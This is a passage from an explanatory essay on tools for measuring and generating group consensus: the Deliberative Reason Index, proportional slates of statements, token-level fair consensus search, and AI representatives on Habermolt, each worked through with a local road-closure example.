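For each pair of people, one correlation measures how similarly they rated the considerations, and the other measures how similarly they ranked the options. Both run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Niemeyer and colleagues plot each pair as a point on a graph and measure its distance from the diagonal, where the two correlations are equal.

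Suppose a parent, a trader and a carer each order four considerations about Mill Lane and four options. For four items, the rank correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. If the parent ranks the considerations 1, 2, 3, 4 and the trader ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, the squared differences are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the correlation is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The table compares two possible groups, and the first contains this pair:

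| Pair | Agreeing group: considerations | Preferences | Gap | Divided group: considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and trader | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Parent and carer | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trader and carer | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average gap | | | 0.8 | | | 0.2 |

Everyone in the agreeing group ranks the options identically, yet its DRI is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The divided group's DRI is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, although the parent and the trader want exactly opposite things. An approval score would instead rate the agreeing group higher.

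A low score isn't always a bad sign, though. The agreeing group may have found a closure that suits three people for three different reasons, which many councils would call a success. The index comes close to Habermas's demand that people agree for the same reasons, so it is open to the same objections.

There is fairly good evidence that the index measures something real. Niemeyer and colleagues applied it to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in 16. One was a citizens' jury in Queensland on what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest, where the score rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors largely agreed on the considerations but not on the options, which the researchers attribute to misleading claims by both sides of the public campaign. In a Swedish study, scores improved substantially in two deliberating groups but not in a control group that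 only took the surveys. Across all the forums, the largest gains came when participants first spent time building trust and agreeing on how to treat one another.

### How a group could score well without listening

Random answers can produce a fairly high DRI. If two people's answers are unrelated on both lists, both correlations will be near zero, and the gap between them will be small. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated random answers and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100.

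Those simulations compare correlations between survey items in two halves of a group, not correlations between people, so the figures may not apply to the formula above. But the formula has the same weakness. With 30 considerations, random answers would score a little over 0.1 for five options and about 0.4 for ten.

Veri, who helped create the index, proposes giving less weight to pairs whose correlations are both below 0.2. With this correction, random answers scored 0.13 and −0.09, and most scores from five real deliberations changed only slightly. The printed formula seems to contain a mistake, because it shrinks the distances for these pairs, which would raise the score. The code is worth checking before using the correction.

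Following a script is harder to guard against than random answering. If every parent repeated one campaign leaflet and every trader repeated another, their considerations and preferences would line up almost perfectly, and the town would score well even if nobody had listened to the other side. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that conformity on both lists would raise the index, and that an expert's framework could do the same if participants absorbed it without noticing. They argue that private surveys and speakers from several sides make this unlikely in a well-run forum. An open online consultation has fewer of these protections.

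People can also close the gap by rationalising, which means changing their reasons to suit the option they already prefer. Flechtner saw signs of this in a small test with AI participants that had adopted viewpoints from real assembly members. After discussion, the AI participants agreed more on the considerations but no more on the options, whereas people in the same assemblies had converged more on the options. The AI groups' DRI did not improve, so the test doesn't show that rationalising raises the score, but under the formula it would if it were consistent enough.

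In the main experiment, groups of AI participants with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 for people. The AI groups also started with only a third of the human groups' spread of opinion, so they had less to reconcile. Flechtner concludes that AI deliberation fails on the contested questions where it matters most, and gives Swiss healthcare as one example. But people made little progress on that topic either, as the Swiss health assembly's score moved only from 0.26 to 0.27 in Veri's figures. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones might do better.

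None of this tests software that mediates between people, where the index would be particularly useful. Participants in the Habermas Machine study rated group statements and their own positions but did not take a DRI survey. Such a survey would have let the researchers check whether people's choices came to fit their reasons or whether the machine had merely produced wording that everyone could accept.

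### Who writes the considerations

A DRI survey can only measure reasons that somebody thought to include. Researchers traditionally collect them from long interviews and media analysis, which is slow and expensive. Flechtner's 2025 thesis automates much of this for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs:

1. Software selects news articles by keyword and converts their text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
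2. It compares the articles with sample statements on seven subtopics, such as hospital planning and the burden on households, and sorts them by similarity.
3. A language model reads the most relevant articles for each subtopic and writes candidate considerations and policy options.
4. People make the final selection.

To check the method, Flechtner also applied it to food policy and compared the results with a survey that people had written for an earlier Swiss assembly.

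Cheaper surveys would let far more towns use the index, and a large body of news probably contains more arguments than a dozen interviews. But it contains only what journalists chose to cover, which probably wouldn't include the carer's 8.30 visit. If the survey has no consideration about home visits, the carer's ratings can't explain the carer's preferences, and the carer would look inconsistent because of a gap in the survey. Organisers could reduce this risk by adding considerations from participants' own comments before the first survey.

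An organiser could also inflate the score through the choice of items. Considerations that clearly belong to one camp will tend to track people's preferences and raise the score, while those that cut across camps will lower it. A council could get a flattering score by leaving out the second kind, so it should publish the items and let participants object to them.

### A slate instead of a winner

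The DQI and the DRI assess a discussion but don't produce a text for a council to read. *Generative Social Choice* replaces the single winning statement with a slate of statements and offers a mathematical guarantee about whom the slate represents. Its method reserves space on the slate for groups in proportion to their size, whereas bridging scores rank highly the statements that appeal across groups.

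The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. It applies to a slate of k statements for n people, where each person is assigned to one statement and each statement gets n/k people (rounded if necessary). The slate fails if, for some possible statement and some rating threshold θ, at least n/k people would each rate that statement at θ or above and rate their assigned statement below θ. Otherwise, it passes.

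Suppose 100 Mill Lane residents get a slate of five statements, so that each statement represents 20 people. Forty want the timed closure, 20 want a complete car ban, 20 want only a zebra crossing, and 20 want an open road with more parking. They rate how well each statement captures their whole view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Everybody gives the welcoming line a 2, or "moderately". Each camp gives its own proposal a 5, and somebody in another camp gives it a 0.

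A search for one statement that keeps the least satisfied resident as happy as possible picks the welcoming line, because its lowest rating is 2 and every real proposal's is 0. The procedure for building a slate works differently:

1. Find the statement with the highest 20th-best rating. The welcoming line manages only 2, while each of the four proposals reaches 5.
2. Add that statement to the slate, assign it to its 20 keenest supporters and set those people aside.
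3. Repeat with everyone who is left until the slate has five statements.

The 40 supporters of the closure get two statements, perhaps one emphasising deliveries and the other the six-month review. Each of the other camps gets one. If an organiser replaced the parking statement with a second statement for a car ban, the 20 residents who want parking would have to accept a statement they rate below 5. The slate would then fail, because all 20 rate the parking statement at 5.

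The requirement of equal-sized blocs also prevents a slate from misrepresenting how many people hold each view. A 2025 follow-up involving two of the same researchers, also called *Generative Social Choice*, points out that a weaker rule would accept a slate with one statement for a proposal and one against it, however few people were on one side. A reader would naturally conclude that the town was evenly split. The follow-up also allows statements of different lengths, so that each view gets space in proportion to its support.

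The researchers designed the method partly to avoid empty text. In their model, each statement has to express an entire viewpoint, and each person is represented by only one statement. The researchers expect that letting several statements each partly represent a person would produce "vague, inoffensive statements".

The researchers tested the method on abortion policy, a highly divisive topic. A language model wrote five statements based on the opinions of 100 US residents. The researchers then surveyed another 100 people and assigned 20 to each statement. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". This is an impressive result for a subject on which a single consensus statement would probably have to say very little.

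The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately for the text that people receive, although it should hold more closely with better models.

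Its protection for small groups is also limited. A group of 19 residents has no claim to a place on a slate of five, and neither do the three wheelchair users who want lower kerbs. Guaranteeing places to groups of three would take a slate of 34 statements, which few councillors would read in full. Even a group of 20 has a fairly weak claim, because satisfying one member is enough to meet the guarantee. Proportional space also rewards recruitment in an open consultation, where a traders' association can earn another statement by signing up enough extra members.

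A slate makes selective quotation easier to spot, but it can't prevent it. A newspaper can still print the one statement it likes.

### Protecting the least satisfied person

Some decisions do require a single text. The Habermas Machine writes complete drafts and then selects one by vote, so unfairness introduced in the drafting may remain. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* makes the choice during the writing, at the level of tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models produce. The method prompts a model with each participant's opinion and uses the probability the model gives each token as a sign of how well that token suits the participant. It then searches for the sequence of tokens that is best for the least satisfied participant.

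Suppose the text so far is "Mill Lane should", and the method is writing for a parent and a trader:

| Continuation | Parent | Trader | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "be" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "close" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "be safe" | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| "close briefly" | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 | 0.12 |

A method that chooses one word at a time picks "be", which is likely to lead to a platitude. Looking two words ahead leads it to "close briefly" instead, because "briefly" removes much of the trader's objection to "close". One reason the paper gives for looking ahead is that a step-by-step search may hedge whenever no single word suits everyone. It tests two ways of looking ahead. Finite lookahead explores a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one, and beam search keeps several promising partial statements going at once.

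The main comparison used three questions from the Habermas Machine's data. It scored each statement by how improbable the model rated it when standing in for the least satisfied participant, so lower scores are better. Beam search scored 2.87 and finite lookahead 4.18. A version of the Habermas procedure that used the same model scored 9.67, and the original machine's statements scored 15.69.

This is a big lead, but the two searches were optimizing almost exactly what the score measures. In a further test, GPT-4.1 ranked the statements on each participant's behalf. The worst rank each method received for any participant averaged 5.07 for beam search, 5.40 for the Habermas procedure and 5.80 for finite lookahead. Simply generating 50 statements and keeping the least surprising one did much better, at 3.33. With either measure, the claim that the method protects the worst-off person rests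 on models' guesses about that person.

One of the three questions was whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. One participant wrote "yes", and another agreed with qualifications. The beam search statement begins, "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". This opening is clear and easy to quote, but it contradicts the participant who said yes.

The score also favours predictable text, such as platitudes. In a single run with 41 opinions from Bowling Green, beam search had by far the best score, 3.29. Its statement mentions housing, public transport, mental health and roads, and ends by calling for a community that is inclusive and welcoming to all. The Habermas procedure had the worst score of the three methods, 14.08, but its statement mentions high-speed internet, traffic cameras, arts education and tenants' rights. The city would probably learn more from the Habermas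 statement. Anyone relying on this measure would also need a check for content, such as the DELTA score combined with some test for truisms.

The paper proves a fairness guarantee for a lottery over many possible statements: no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. The search for a single statement has no such guarantee, but a council that used the lottery would struggle to explain to residents why it had drawn their common position at random.

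### AI representatives

On Habermolt, a public platform, AI representatives both write and judge statements. A representative interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can join deliberations while the user is away. In a deliberation, it writes an opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposals. The platform picks the winner using the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does, and recalculates the result whenever somebody edits an opinion or adds a statement.

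*Habermolt* compares the winning statements from ten deliberations with statements from nine other methods. Two AI judges scored each statement from 1 to 5 on how readily a policymaker could act on it. Level 1 is a pure principle, level 2 suggests a direction without specifics, and level 5 reads like drafted law. The judges also estimated whether each participant would feel better represented by the statement or by a simple AI summary.

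| Method | Better represented than by the summary | Actionability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winning statements | 62% and 93% | 2.2 and 1.5 |
| One AI draft with instructions to be specific | 26% and 87% | 3.9 and 2.9 |

The two figures in each cell come from the two judges. The paper concludes that representativeness and actionability trade off, because a statement close to everybody's view tends to be generic. This is some of the most direct evidence for the worry about quotable consensus, especially since the winning statements still scored about level 2 even though the platform instructs the representatives to rank vague statements low.

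But the trade-off depends heavily on which judge is right. According to the first, people would prefer the specific draft to the summary much less often than they would prefer Habermolt's winner. According to the second, they would prefer it nearly as often, and would get a much more useful text. Ten deliberations with no human ratings aren't enough to show which judge is right. Asking the users would be an easy way to find out.

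Unlike a group summary, the system keeps each person's opinion separate and editable. It also keeps each person's order of preference. The main loss is deliberation, because users don't have to hear anyone else's reasons and a representative can't reconsider an opinion on its user's behalf.

Some of the differences between people also disappear. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive.

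Users are supposed to correct opinions that misrepresent them, but only eight of the 91 users whose representatives had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Users who complained often wanted to soften a claim that their representative had made too absolute, such as calling AI "essential" infrastructure. Those who revised nothing may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that many never read what their representatives had submitted.

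### Links, challenges and minority reports

Organisers can also keep reasons and disagreement visible without a new score, by changing what they publish and who can alter it. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that AI syntheses should show irreconcilable tensions and the reasons behind people's preferences as well as the common ground. They compare a good synthesis to a compass, which helps a group find its way but doesn't dictate the route, so on their view a synthesis should never be binding.

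If a report prints the strongest disagreement next to each agreement, somebody has to decide which disagreement is strongest. If the rule is the largest gap in approval between parents and traders, Mill Lane's strongest disagreement would be over the car ban, with a gap of 75 points, rather than the timed closure, with 15. The report would then feature the dispute over a ban the council may never consider and omit the traders' worry about the closure. An organiser who wants a quiet meeting could also deliberately choose a harmless disagreement.

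Minority reports avoid this by letting dissenters write their own account, as judges on many courts do when they publish dissenting opinions. The council would print the traders' account unedited. The difficulty is deciding how many signatures to require, since a threshold of 20 would stop the carer from filing a report, while a threshold of one could bring the council fifty reports. A reasonable compromise might be to accept a short statement from anyone who objects and a longer one from any group above a set size.

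Summaries also tend to represent unusual opinions a little less well than common ones, and linking each claim to its source comments helps with this. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes splitting a statement into clauses and finding the comments most similar to each one. The software would then remove those comments, regenerate the clause and check whether it changes. The carer could ask what became of the comment about the 8.30 visit, and a councillor could ask where "concerns about access" came from.

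Similarity alone would be weak evidence of influence, because a comment may resemble a clause without having shaped it. The removal test is better but can also mislead. If four residents all mention access, removing any one of their comments may leave the clause unchanged, so each comment would appear to have had no influence. The software would need to remove related comments together. Readers also can't tell from the links which views never reached the text, so they need a list of comments that no clause draws on.

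The proposal would also change how the software selects a draft. Endorsement would be only one part of the score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects each cluster of comments, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure counts important criticisms that the draft omits. Suppose the welcoming line scores 0.95 on endorsement, 0.4 on coverage, 0.2 on diversity and 0.8 on erasure, and the closure with its objections attached scores 0.72, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. If each measure has a weight of 0.25 and erasure is subtracted, the closure wins by 0.43 to 0.19. If endorsement has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the welcoming line wins by 0.65 to 0.60.

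Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome while appearing to care about all four terms. The paper suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on limits for the weights. The three new terms also rely on similarity scores, which distinguish poorly between a statement and its opposite, so a draft could get credit for covering the traders by mentioning trade in a sentence that dismisses their concerns.

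Letting participants challenge a clause is the best protection against this, because the traders would recognise the misrepresentation even if the software missed it. Under the proposal, each person may make 3 + 2 × (1 − p) challenges per round, where p is the share of participants in that person's cluster. With 800 parents and 200 traders, each parent would get 3.4 challenges and each trader 4.6, before rounding. The parents would still have about three times as many challenges in total. The extra allowance helps a small group a little, but requiring somebody to answer each challenge and publish the answer matters more.

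People also have to use the power they have, and Habermolt's users mostly didn't. The assembly in Esch handled this better by making correction part of the session. An online consultation could similarly send the carer only the clause that draws on their comment and ask whether it is right, which is a much smaller request than reviewing a whole report.
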